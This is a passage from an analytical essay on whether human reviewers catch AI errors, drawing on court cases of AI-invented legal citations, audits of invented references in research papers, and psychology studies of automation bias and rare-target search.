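A lawyer could have found most invented cases and false quotations in minutes. Leaving them in a brief is evidence against human review only if the lawyer had good reason to check. Premise 2, that lawyers have both training and strong reasons to check, combines three conditions that don't always occur together: the lawyer knows about the duty to check, faces a penalty for neglecting it, and expects somebody to notice. A lawyer who knows the duty and fears the penalty may still skip the check if getting caught seems unlikely.

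Lawyers clearly have a duty to check their citations. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. But a lawyer can know this rule without knowing that a chatbot may invent a case, and many who filed false citations apparently didn't know that.

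### Who files false citations

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* identifies the 129 firms and government offices behind the filings in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database. The cases all involved lawyers or paralegals, and their orders date from June 2023 to early October 2025. Solo practitioners made up 65 of the 129 (50.4%), and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 51 (39.5%). Only 11 firms had more than 25 lawyers, and two of those, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy, family and tax disputes.

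Pfefferkorn didn't compare these shares with the share of all briefs that small practices file. Small practices are common in the United States, so part of the pattern would appear even if every lawyer were equally careful. Still, the typical lawyer in these cases had few or no colleagues to catch a mistake. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, little support and personal troubles, all of which made checking hard before AI.

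She found that in many of the cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. Courts identified the tool in only 34 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six, and Lexis's in three. Lawyers have long relied on Westlaw and Lexis for the text of real decisions, so trusting their AI products was a more understandable mistake than trusting a general chatbot.

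Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse every year. Charlotin had added dozens of cases to his database since the American Bar Association's warning of July 2024. Pfefferkorn doubts that every lawyer will get the message until every court demands a signed declaration and every state bar requires training on AI. Even then, she expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file an unchecked brief.

### A leading firm with compulsory training

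Sullivan & Cromwell already had compulsory training when it asked a New York bankruptcy court for emergency relief on 9 April 2026, on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) describes it as one of Wall Street's prominent firms, and Above the Law's *Sullivan Cromwell Files Emergency Please Don't Sanction Us for All These AI* (2026) reports that it advises OpenAI on the safe and ethical deployment of AI. A week after the filing, the partner Andrew Dietderich learned that the motion contained false citations, which another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had spotted.

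Dietderich apologised to Chief Judge Martin Glenn and described the firm's precautions in a letter on 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). Lawyers must complete two training modules before they get access to generative AI tools, and the firm tracks completion. The modules cover invented citations, what has happened to lawyers who filed them, and the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires lawyers to independently check every answer and citation from an AI program.

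Dietderich admitted two lapses. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's general review of citations did not find the errors. The first lapse was a skipped check. In the second, someone may have checked the citations and missed the errors, but he didn't explain who did the review or whether they looked anything up.

A schedule attached to the letter corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections concern page numbers. Others replace quotations, including one about defendants who had supposedly "obscured the disposition of estate assets". Dietderich attributed some of the errors to people but did not say which errors. The schedule also corrects five other documents in the case, where the firm found no sign of AI errors. The mistakes in those documents included a misquoted bankruptcy rule and wrong titles for two human rights reports. So the firm's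 review was missing ordinary human mistakes as well as AI errors.

The firm had an interest in making its rules look rigorous, and no outsider has confirmed that its lawyers followed them on other matters. But misleading a judge about them in an apology would have been reckless, so the firm's account of its training is probably accurate. The case shows that a lawyer at a firm with a great deal to lose can be clearly told to check citations and still not do it. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, because nobody outside the firm knows how many of its other AI-assisted filings were properly checked.

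### When checking pays

Lawyers are trained to check citations, but a busy lawyer also has to find the time. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of containing a false citation, and a filed false citation has a 50% chance of being caught. A lawyer who never checks will get caught on 5% of briefs. Suppose also that checking takes 2.5 hours, enough to look up 30 cases at 2 minutes each and search for about 22 quotations at 4 minutes each. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the check costs $750. Checking saves money only if being caught costs more than $750 ÷ 0.05, or $15,000.

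In general, the break-even cost is the cost of checking divided by the product of the two probabilities. The calculation assumes that a check finds every error, and all the figures are invented. Changing one at a time shows how much depends on them:

| Assumption changed | Chance of a false citation | Chance of being caught | Cost of checking | Break-even cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
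| None | 10% | 50% | $750 | $15,000 |
| Only an existence check (1 hour) | 10% | 50% | $300 | $6,000 |
| Full support check (7.5 hours) | 10% | 50% | $2,250 | $45,000 |
| Lawyer thinks the tool rarely errs | 1% | 50% | $750 | $150,000 |
| Lawyer expects nobody to look | 10% | 5% | $750 | $150,000 |
| Judge is already suspicious | 10% | 100% | $750 | $7,500 |

Lawyers decide whether to check citations based on how likely they think a false one is. Someone who has never heard that chatbots invent cases will put that chance near zero, so even a large fine won't make checking seem worthwhile. The true chance could be far above 10%. At the 6.57% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a brief with 30 citations would have an 87% chance of containing at least one false citation, if the errors were independent. The break-even cost would then be only about $1,700.

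### What being caught costs

The $5,000 penalty in *Mata* is a third of the $15,000 break-even figure, and many cases in Charlotin's database end with only a warning. If half of the lawyers who are caught get a warning and the other half pay $5,000, the average fine is $2,500.

Some judges have concluded that such penalties are too small. In July 2025, Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, sanctioned three lawyers who had filed fabricated citations while representing the state's prison department. According to Alabama Political Reporter's *Judge sanctions Alabama lawyers over fake AI citations in filing* (2025), she wrote that the misconduct demanded far more than the "reprimands and modest fines" that had become common. She removed the lawyers from the case and ordered them to show her ruling to all their clients and to opposing counsel and judges in their other cases. She also criticised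 the department for keeping them on, since a sanction has little effect if the client doesn't mind.

The largest payments in the cases that follow are $17,200, $31,100 (shared by two law firms) and $38,877.59. In each case, the lawyers had filed more false citations after someone pointed out the first ones. A lawyer deciding whether to check an ordinary brief would have more reason to expect a warning or a small fine.

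But the fine is often the smaller part of what a lawyer loses. A lawyer who spends 20 hours answering a judge's questions loses $6,000 of work at $300 an hour, and their career may suffer lasting damage. Matthew Reeves, one of the lawyers Manasco sanctioned, was then a partner at the firm Butler Snow. The Law Reporters' *Lawyer Faces Fresh Reprimand Over AI 'Hallucination' Filings as Fallout Widens* reports that the firm's website no longer lists him, and that he asked Alabama's justices for leniency because of the professional and personal consequences he had already suffered. Mealey's *Lawyer Suspended; Court 'Deeply Troubled' By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reports that another federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer from practising in the district in May 2026, but that lawyer had also destroyed evidence of his AI use.

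Even a small risk of losing a job or clients outweighs the usual fine. If getting caught carries a one-in-ten chance of losing a job or clients worth $150,000, the expected loss is $15,000, and checking is worthwhile even without a fine. Lawyers may not think about this risk when they file, because the deadline is certain and close, while the loss is unlikely and months away.

Courts have also punished clients, which makes the incentive harder to judge. A client who loses a case because of the lawyer's false citations may sue for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests, or may leave, or may do neither. Courts also sometimes punish the lawyer but not the employer. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) describes a case in which a bankruptcy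 judge publicly reprimanded a senior lawyer for filings with fake citations, while her former firm, Gordon Rees, avoided court sanctions.

### The odds of being caught

Lawyers have always cited cases carelessly. Bryan Garner, a legal writing expert, says in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* that for a long time checking a citation often seemed not worth the effort, because the consequences of an error were modest. He compares the recent sanctions to speed cameras, which make drivers careful only while the cameras keep catching people. Invented cases are easy to catch, but he expects the remaining errors to become subtler, such as a real case cited for more than it held, which would lower the odds of being caught.

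Garner adds that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check their citations. Some judges have citations checked, and he says the law clerks of Judge Guido Calabresi, on the federal appeals court in New York, grade the reliability of a brief's citations before the judge reads its arguments. Opposing lawyers also have a reason to check. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay for the time another lawyer had spent exposing his false citations. According to the National Law Review (2026), the judge reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report such errors, and the award may give them a financial motive to do so.

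Nobody knows the actual odds that a false citation will be caught, because the ones nobody notices leave no record. A reader who checks may also find only some of the errors, as in a California insurance dispute where the first reader noticed two of roughly nine.

### Lawyers who did it again

Several lawyers still didn't check their citations after a warning, which should have given them a stronger reason to. After a warning, the judge will probably examine the next filing closely, and the lawyer knows that the drafting method produces false citations. If the next draft is almost certain to contain one and the judge is almost certain to find it, the break-even cost of being caught falls to about $750, the price of the check.

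In the California case, the plaintiff's lawyers worked at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to manage part of the case, described what happened in a 2025 order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California). A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a ten-page brief and sent the outline to colleagues at K&L Gates, who worked it into the brief. They didn't know AI had produced the outline and didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

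Wilner couldn't confirm two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers the same day. Within hours they sent a revised brief without those two citations, thanked him for catching them, and assured him they had "addressed and updated" the rest. But the lawyers had removed the errors Wilner found without checking for others, and the revised brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors. This is weaker evidence about incentives than it appears, because the K&L Gates lawyers still didn't know AI had written the research, and two bad citations may have looked like slips.

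Wilner had found the false authorities persuasive and nearly relied on them in an order. He ruled that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith", threw out the briefs, refused the documents the plaintiff had requested, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He penalized no individual lawyer, because he thought their apologies were sincere.

In Alabama, the lawyer knew that AI was the source. Perry Hall, a solo practitioner according to Bloomberg Law's *Alabama justices toss case over egregious attorney AI misuse*, represented two grandchildren in a dispute over family trusts. According to Justice McCool's opinion for the Alabama Supreme Court in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart* (2026), the opposing lawyers identified several nonexistent cases and many false quotations in Hall's opening brief. In a footnote to his reply, Hall apologised for misquoting two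 academic articles and blamed an AI research tool. "The mistake will not recur," he wrote. The next sentence cited two nonexistent cases, one of which his opponents had already told him was fictitious.

More false citations appeared throughout the reply. Justice Cook, who agreed with the result, found it hard to imagine how this could have happened unless Hall had used AI to write the apology too. If so, Hall may not have looked closely even at his own promise to be careful. In April 2026, the court dismissed the appeal, ordered Hall to pay $17,200 and double court costs, and referred him to the state bar. It also required another lawyer to sign his future filings there. Justice Sellers objected to dismissing the appeal for a lawyer's misconduct, since the clients had surely never approved the false citations. Cook also usually preferred to penalise lawyers rather than clients, but thought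 Hall's repeated false citations justified an exception.

Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner in New York, received the most warnings. Judge Katherine Polk Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that he filed a motion to dismiss a trademark claim in June 2025, and that 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, sent Feldman a list of the errors. Feldman replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database, and asked MacMull to check his new draft. MacMull refused and told the court.

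Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His response contained a long passage about the scribes of ancient Assyria and a quotation attributed to *Mata* that came from a law firm's website. She warned him again, in writing, that using new technology didn't excuse him from verifying cases. Three weeks later he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another case that didn't exist. The case he meant to cite was real, and he had cited it correctly in an earlier letter to the court.

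At a hearing that August, Feldman testified that he had put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time to go. Looking up all 60 cases at two minutes each would have taken two hours.

Failla found that Feldman either knew his citations were false or deliberately avoided finding out, which in law also counts as bad faith. On 5 February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. MacMull later asked for $43,086.59 for his work on the false citations. In October, Failla awarded him $38,877.59, having cut the fees by 10% mainly because Feldman was a solo practitioner with limited means.

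These cases are memorable partly because they are unusual. A lawyer who starts checking everything after one warning doesn't appear in the records again. Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers in more than one of her 114 cases, though one of them appeared in four within 30 days. Her count excludes repeated errors within a single case, such as Feldman's, and later errors that nobody noticed. Still, it is some evidence that most lawyers change their behavior after being caught once.

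### Weak incentives, or strong ones that didn't work

The incentives may have been weaker than they look. A lawyer could reasonably expect a first offence to bring a modest fine or a warning, or perhaps no consequence at all. Much of the heaviest punishment fell on clients. Wilner thought that seeing a client lose because of fake law would "undoubtedly" deter lawyers, but Feldman gave evasive answers when he testified, even though his client had already been warned of default judgment. If the incentives were weak, premise 2 overstates the lawyers' reasons to check, and their failures are weaker evidence of how reviewers behave when they have a strong reason to check.

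The opposite explanation is that the incentives were strong and didn't work. With two hours of searching, Feldman would have avoided a finding of bad faith and his client would not have lost the case. Hall had an opponent reading every citation. Sullivan & Cromwell had compulsory training, a written rule and a reputation worth far more than the cost of checking one motion. If so, larger fines would add little.

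The first explanation fits ordinary first offences better, because the sums were often small and the odds of discovery uncertain. The second fits Hall and Feldman, but they are extreme cases, and a lawyer who keeps filing false citations under a judge's scrutiny may be unlike other reviewers. Neither explanation fits the lawyers at K&L Gates very well. They had reason to fix the brief, and apparently believed they had done so by deleting the two citations Wilner mentioned. A larger fine has much less effect on someone who thinks the checking is already done than on someone who knowingly takes a risk.

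New database entries fell during 2026 while courts were imposing heavier sanctions, but this doesn't necessarily show that penalties work. Charlotin credits better models and tools, which would produce the same decline even if lawyers checked no more than before.

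## How often checking fails, and what the counts cannot show

The fall in new database entries during 2026 is hard to interpret because the database counts only errors that the filer missed and a court then noticed. Premise 3, that the people responsible often did not catch the errors, is about the share of all errors that they missed. The catch rate, the share they caught, measures this directly. A lawyer who removes nine of the ten false citations in a draft has a catch rate of 90%, while a lawyer who never checks a draft with one false citation has a catch rate of 0%. Both file a brief with one false citation, and a court that noticed the two errors would record them in the same way.

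### What the number of recorded cases depends on

Four quantities determine how many cases end up on record:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts with a false citation × share of those the filer misses × share of filed errors that someone finds and a court records

The third quantity is one minus the filer's catch rate, measured here per draft rather than per citation. Suppose courts have recorded 500 cases of false citations, 10% of AI-assisted drafts contain a false citation, and courts record half of the filings with false citations that reach them. If lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents, 10,000 drafts contained a false citation, and courts would have recorded 5,000 cases without any checking. They recorded a tenth of that, so filers caught 90%. If lawyers filed only 10,000 AI-assisted documents, courts would have recorded 500 cases without any checking, so the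 catch rate is 0%.

The catch rate is therefore one minus the ratio of recorded cases to the cases that courts would have recorded without any checking. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is correct, and every row is consistent with the same 500 recorded cases.

| AI-assisted filings | Drafts with a false citation | Filed errors found and recorded | Records if nobody checked | Filers' catch rate |
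|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 500 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 50% | 5,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5% | 500 | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 50% | 50,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 50% |

The figure of 500 is realistic, since Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer. Each of the other figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Growth in the count is just as ambiguous. Liu and colleagues cite Chang's (2026) argument that cheaper drafting will probably increase the number of filings, as more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. If AI-assisted filings double and nothing else changes, recorded cases double too, even though lawyers check as carefully as before.

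### What the court data can narrow

The most helpful evidence would be an audit that checked every citation in all of one court's filings over a month, or in a random sample of filings. It would show how many filings contain a false citation, and a comparison with the court's decisions would show how many of those the court noticed. Nobody appears to have published such an audit. Even a good one would miss the errors that lawyers removed before filing. Counting those would require the drafts, which firms have good reason to keep private.

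At the rates Liu and colleagues measured for the more recent free ChatGPT models, a draft with 20 citations would have a 22% to 74% chance of containing at least one false citation, if errors were independent. With 100,000 filings and half of the filed errors recorded, those figures would raise the catch rate from 90% to between 95% and 99%. But many lawyers use AI for only part of a brief, or use a tool connected to a legal database, so the true share of drafts with a false citation may be lower.

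The number of AI-assisted filings could be very large. Liu and colleagues report that 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, gives an estimate of 66 million state court cases a year. A million AI-assisted filings over three years could come from a small fraction of these cases.

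The share of errors that courts record could be very small. The UNSW researchers collected 520 cases from ten countries and regions between January 2023 and September 2025, and they explain why many others go unrecorded. Court staff or an opponent may raise the problem early, and the parties may fix it before a hearing. A judge may not mention it in the final decision, or the court may not publish the decision. Sometimes nobody notices the error. In the United States, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), most cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. The eleven opinions were found through a Westlaw search, so they come mostly from the minority of courts whose opinions are easy to find.

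The best national count outside the United States has the same limits. For *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched public decisions for phrases judges use when they can't verify an authority. Between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 82 of the 111 decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had produced the false cases.

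Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation-checking tool, calls the 211 a minimum. In 54 of the decisions, the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, and errors that everyone missed don't appear in the count. The count is also weak evidence about trained reviewers, because 87 of the 111 decisions concern people representing themselves. At most 24 concern lawyers, across all of Canada in a little over two years. That is a small number, but it is compatible with almost any catch rate unless we know how many AI-assisted filings Canadian lawyers made.

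Lawyers also missed citation errors before they had AI. Liu and colleagues report that their AI checker found more than ten mistakes in federal appellate briefs from before ChatGPT, such as a citation to volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276. These typing errors are much less serious than an invented case, but looking up the citations would have exposed them too.

### Invented references in research papers

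Research papers offer better data. Anyone can read a published paper's reference list, even if nobody has complained about it, so researchers can examine every paper from a conference and report the share with an invented reference. Four studies have done this, mostly for computing conferences.

| Papers | Examined | With an invented or invalid reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
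| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% |
| AI and security venues, 2020–2025 | 56,381 | 604 | 1.1% |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | about 300 | 7 | 2.3% |

The studies used different methods, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. The figures for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, come from GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), GPTZero's program flagged references that it couldn't find on the web, in academic databases or through their links. Its staff then checked each flag by hand and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers. Ansari classified these from GPTZero's notes and didn't repeat the search.

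Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined the three main conferences on language technology. They extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers, selected those that seemed to cite a paper from these conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and compared the titles with databases. They found 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious reference and checked these by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each paper. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as the authors and the venue. They confirmed invented references in 295 papers, 154 of them from EMNLP 2025.

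*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample of any of the studies. It used software to compare 2.2 million references with known publications. It found 604 papers with invalid references, a wider category than references invented by AI. The sample goes back to 2020, before ChatGPT, when people already made mistakes in reference lists.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) applied the strictest test in *Testing Our Foundations*, their study of computing education conferences and journals. They selected 464 suspicious references, searched for each by hand, and had a second person search for any that still seemed to have no matching publication. A reference counted only if it also contained verifiably false details. Thirty met this test, and seventeen of those were in seven papers from the 2026 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, up from three references in three papers the year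 before.

Checking by hand, the teams found an invented reference in only one in ten of the papers that Sakai and colleagues' software flagged, and in only about one in fifteen of Denny and colleagues' candidates. Most of the other flags came from unusual formatting, gaps in a database or ordinary mistakes in references to real works. A count that relied on the software alone would have been many times too high. The confirmed counts are probably too low, though, because both teams checked only certain kinds of references.

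### Whether anyone checked the references

These percentages describe published papers and, like the court records, don't give a catch rate. Measuring that rate requires comparing the errors before a review with the errors after it, which Yin and colleagues did for two kinds of review in their audit of research papers. They compared the rate of references that match no known work with the rate before language models became common, and treated the excess as invented.

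Researchers followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) to their published versions. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% remained after peer review, editing and the authors' own revisions. This figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so journals may have kept out more invented references than it suggests. On arXiv, where moderators screen papers before posting them, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got through. The moderators don't audit reference lists, and they stopped the other 21% mostly by rejecting papers that had other faults, since rejected papers contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones.

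These catch rates are very low, but the reviewers generally weren't looking for citation errors. Conferences and journals ask reviewers to judge whether a paper's methods and claims are sound, and few ask them to look up its references. Denny and colleagues think finding these errors often takes more work than anyone can expect of a reviewer. Sakai and colleagues add that many reviewers have to assess several papers on unfamiliar subjects in a short time.

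Ansari gives a different explanation. Each of the 100 NeurIPS references had more than one false feature, such as a plausible title combined with a working link to an unrelated paper, and he argues that this combination defeats the shortcuts reviewers use. It may have fooled some of them. But Ansari classes 66 of the 100 as complete inventions, which he says should be trivial to detect, and one of the references that passed review listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". Each NeurIPS paper had three to five expert reviewers, and probably none of them read that entry and found it convincing, so most of these failures look like omitted checks.

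The authors had a clearer duty to check, but their catch rate is unknown because published papers don't show where each reference came from. By August 2025, about 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, according to Yin and colleagues, who also cite experiments in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. At the lowest of those rates, about 20%, authors who got 2% of their references from a model caught almost none of the inventions. If they got 10% from a model, 2% of all references would have been invented before checking, and the authors caught about 80% of them.

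So premise 3 is well supported as a claim about numbers, since professionals have missed very many errors they could have caught by looking them up. As a claim about rates, it is well supported only for journal review and arXiv moderation, where checking references was rarely anybody's task.

### What opponents and judges caught

The court records also contain evidence that human oversight can work, because someone caught every false citation in them. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often find the invented cases and that judges sometimes do. Other lawyers spotted the errors in both Feldman's brief and Sullivan & Cromwell's motion.

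These readers had the same databases as the lawyers who filed the briefs and no better training, but they had a reason to check the citations. A lawyer finishing a brief wants to file it and has little wish to find that the best precedent doesn't exist, while an opponent who finds this may win the motion. The recorded cases therefore add to the evidence that people can catch an AI system's confident mistakes, at least of this kind.

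The counts don't show how reliably opponents catch false citations. When an opponent misses one, the case reaches the records only if somebody else finds it, as has happened several times. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for fabricated citations. The court refused to award attorney fees to the other side, which seems to have learned of the problem only when the court raised it. In a Minneapolis case two months later, a judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked the nonexistent cases his opponent cited.

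In a California dispute over custody of a pet dog, Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter to her former partner's lawyer. That lawyer had good reason to challenge the cases, since they supported the other side, but replied without questioning them and then cited them in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed with the former partner that the trial court was wrong to rely on the cases, but it refused to reverse because the former partner's own lawyer had put them in the order.

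An opponent's motive to check citations may be weaker than it seems, because it depends on the point in dispute. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) reports on *Dec v. Mullin*, an appeal about a visa waiver. The opening brief contained two nonexistent cases and a false quotation, and opposing counsel didn't report them. All three were in the section on the standard of review, which explains how closely an appeals court examines the decision below. The two sides often agree on that standard, so an opponent gains little by reading the cases. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that lawyers used to check an opponent's citations only if they looked odd or supported something unusual. That practice would miss an invented case with a plausible name, cited for a routine point.

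Courts are now trying to strengthen lawyers' motive to check citations. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the judge urged lawyers to flag citation errors because the risk was otherwise "too great that such errors will persist undetected". Barago's *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (2026) tells lawyers not to assume anything about the other side's authorities, even that they exist.

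In principle, courts could estimate how many false citations both opponents and judges miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that opponents find 300 and judges, working separately, find 200, with 100 on both lists. The judges found a third of the opponents' 300. If they also found a third of all the false citations, there were 600 in total, and both groups missed 200 of them. The method works only if neither group relies on the other, and judges often learn of a false citation from the opponent. A court whose clerks check each brief before anyone reads the response could supply suitable figures, and perhaps Judge Calabresi's clerks could do so.

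The estimate would still be too low for misdescribed sources, because the opponent and the judge are both likely to miss a subtle misdescription.

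## Why reviewers do not look, and what they miss when they do

A lawyer who files a false citation either never looked it up or looked and missed the error. Psychologists studied both failures long before chatbots existed, mostly in pilots, radiologists and people watching instrument panels. Their experiments help explain why trained people stop checking. Newer experiments with language models measure how often people who examine a machine's answer notice that it is wrong, which can't be learned from court records.

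### Trusting a machine that is usually right

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared two groups on a simulated flight task. One group monitored the instruments unaided. The other also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Both groups could see the instruments, which were always right. The unaided group did better at monitoring. People with the computer missed events that it failed to report, and they followed its recommendations even when the instruments and their own training contradicted them.

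Skitka and colleagues used "error of omission" for missing an event that the machine hadn't mentioned, and "error of commission" for acting on the machine's wrong advice. These terms describe how the machine misled the person, not whether the person skipped a check or made one that failed. A lawyer who files an invented case has made an error of commission, whether or not anyone looked at the citation. A lawyer who misses a binding precedent because the research tool didn't find it has made an error of omission.

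In a later experiment, participants who knew they would have to answer for their performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The researchers attributed errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission partly to ignoring contradictory information and partly to a belief that the machine's judgement was better than one's own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, gives much the same reasons, that people overlook signs of an error or consider the system superior.

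Complacency is the related habit of paying too little attention to a machine because it has worked well so far. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that people became complacent when they had several tasks at once and the automated one competed with the others for their attention. Both experts and novices did this, and practice alone didn't get rid of it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did two flight tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught fewer of its failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught the failures well.

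Like other people doing several tasks at once, a lawyer finishing a brief has to divide attention among the argument, the deadline, the client and the citations, which already look finished.

Experience can teach even a careful lawyer to stop checking citations, because a more accurate drafting tool gives fewer reminders that it can be wrong. Suppose a tool invents one citation in a hundred, and a lawyer looks up all 20 citations in each of five briefs. The checking would take over three hours, and there is a 37% chance that the lawyer would find no false citations. Some lawyers who found none would conclude that they were wasting their time. At the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the chance of finding none would be about 0.1%.

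Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that people who never check a tool's answers "don't ever get to the ground truth" and so have no reason to question the tool. Their trust can therefore stop matching its actual reliability, as one of the older studies listed in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) found.

### When someone else is also checking

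A second reviewer may not fix this. Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews on the flight task were just as likely as individuals to miss what the computer didn't flag and to follow its wrong advice.

The usual explanation is that each person relies on the other. Suppose one careful reviewer would catch 80% of the errors. Two such reviewers working independently would catch 96%. But if each checks less carefully because the other is there, and catches only 50%, together they would catch 75%, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone.

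The crew experiment doesn't prove this explanation, since two people can also miss the same thing for the same reason. But the explanation fits the California insurance dispute, where the K&L Gates lawyers could easily have assumed that their colleagues at Ellis George had read the cases.

### Searching for something that is rarely there

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they keep looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

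The effect also occurs in experts doing their own jobs. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article about a screening study, reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were as rare as they are in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. So they had the skill to recognise many of the cancers they missed.

Haste explains some of the difference. When targets are rare, people decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each picture, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that letting people correct their previous answer readily reduced the misses, which suggests that people had often seen the target but answered too fast. Dewis, Hout and colleagues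 (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in their own experiment with 60 people to drifting attention.

Trying harder or adding people doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers later tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that raised the detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, and it also produced more false alarms. Money has some effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets paid the same, but how often a target appeared still influenced people more than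 its reward.

False references can be as rare as cancers in screening. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and Yin and colleagues estimated that about four in every 1,000 references on arXiv were invented by August 2025. A referee who reads down a reference list hoping to spot a false entry is therefore searching for a rare target, which people are known to do badly.

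The comparison has an important limit, however, because a radiologist has to recognise a tumour by eye and can't tell from the image whether the judgement was right. A lawyer who types a citation into a database gets a clear result, no matter how rare false citations are. Rarity can explain why lawyers skim a list of cases and notice nothing, or why they look up the first ten and stop, but not why somebody would look up an invented case, find a different one at that page, and file the brief anyway.

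### People using language models

The older studies used simulated cockpits and instrument panels, but people treat AI advice in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. According to the report, the strength of automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

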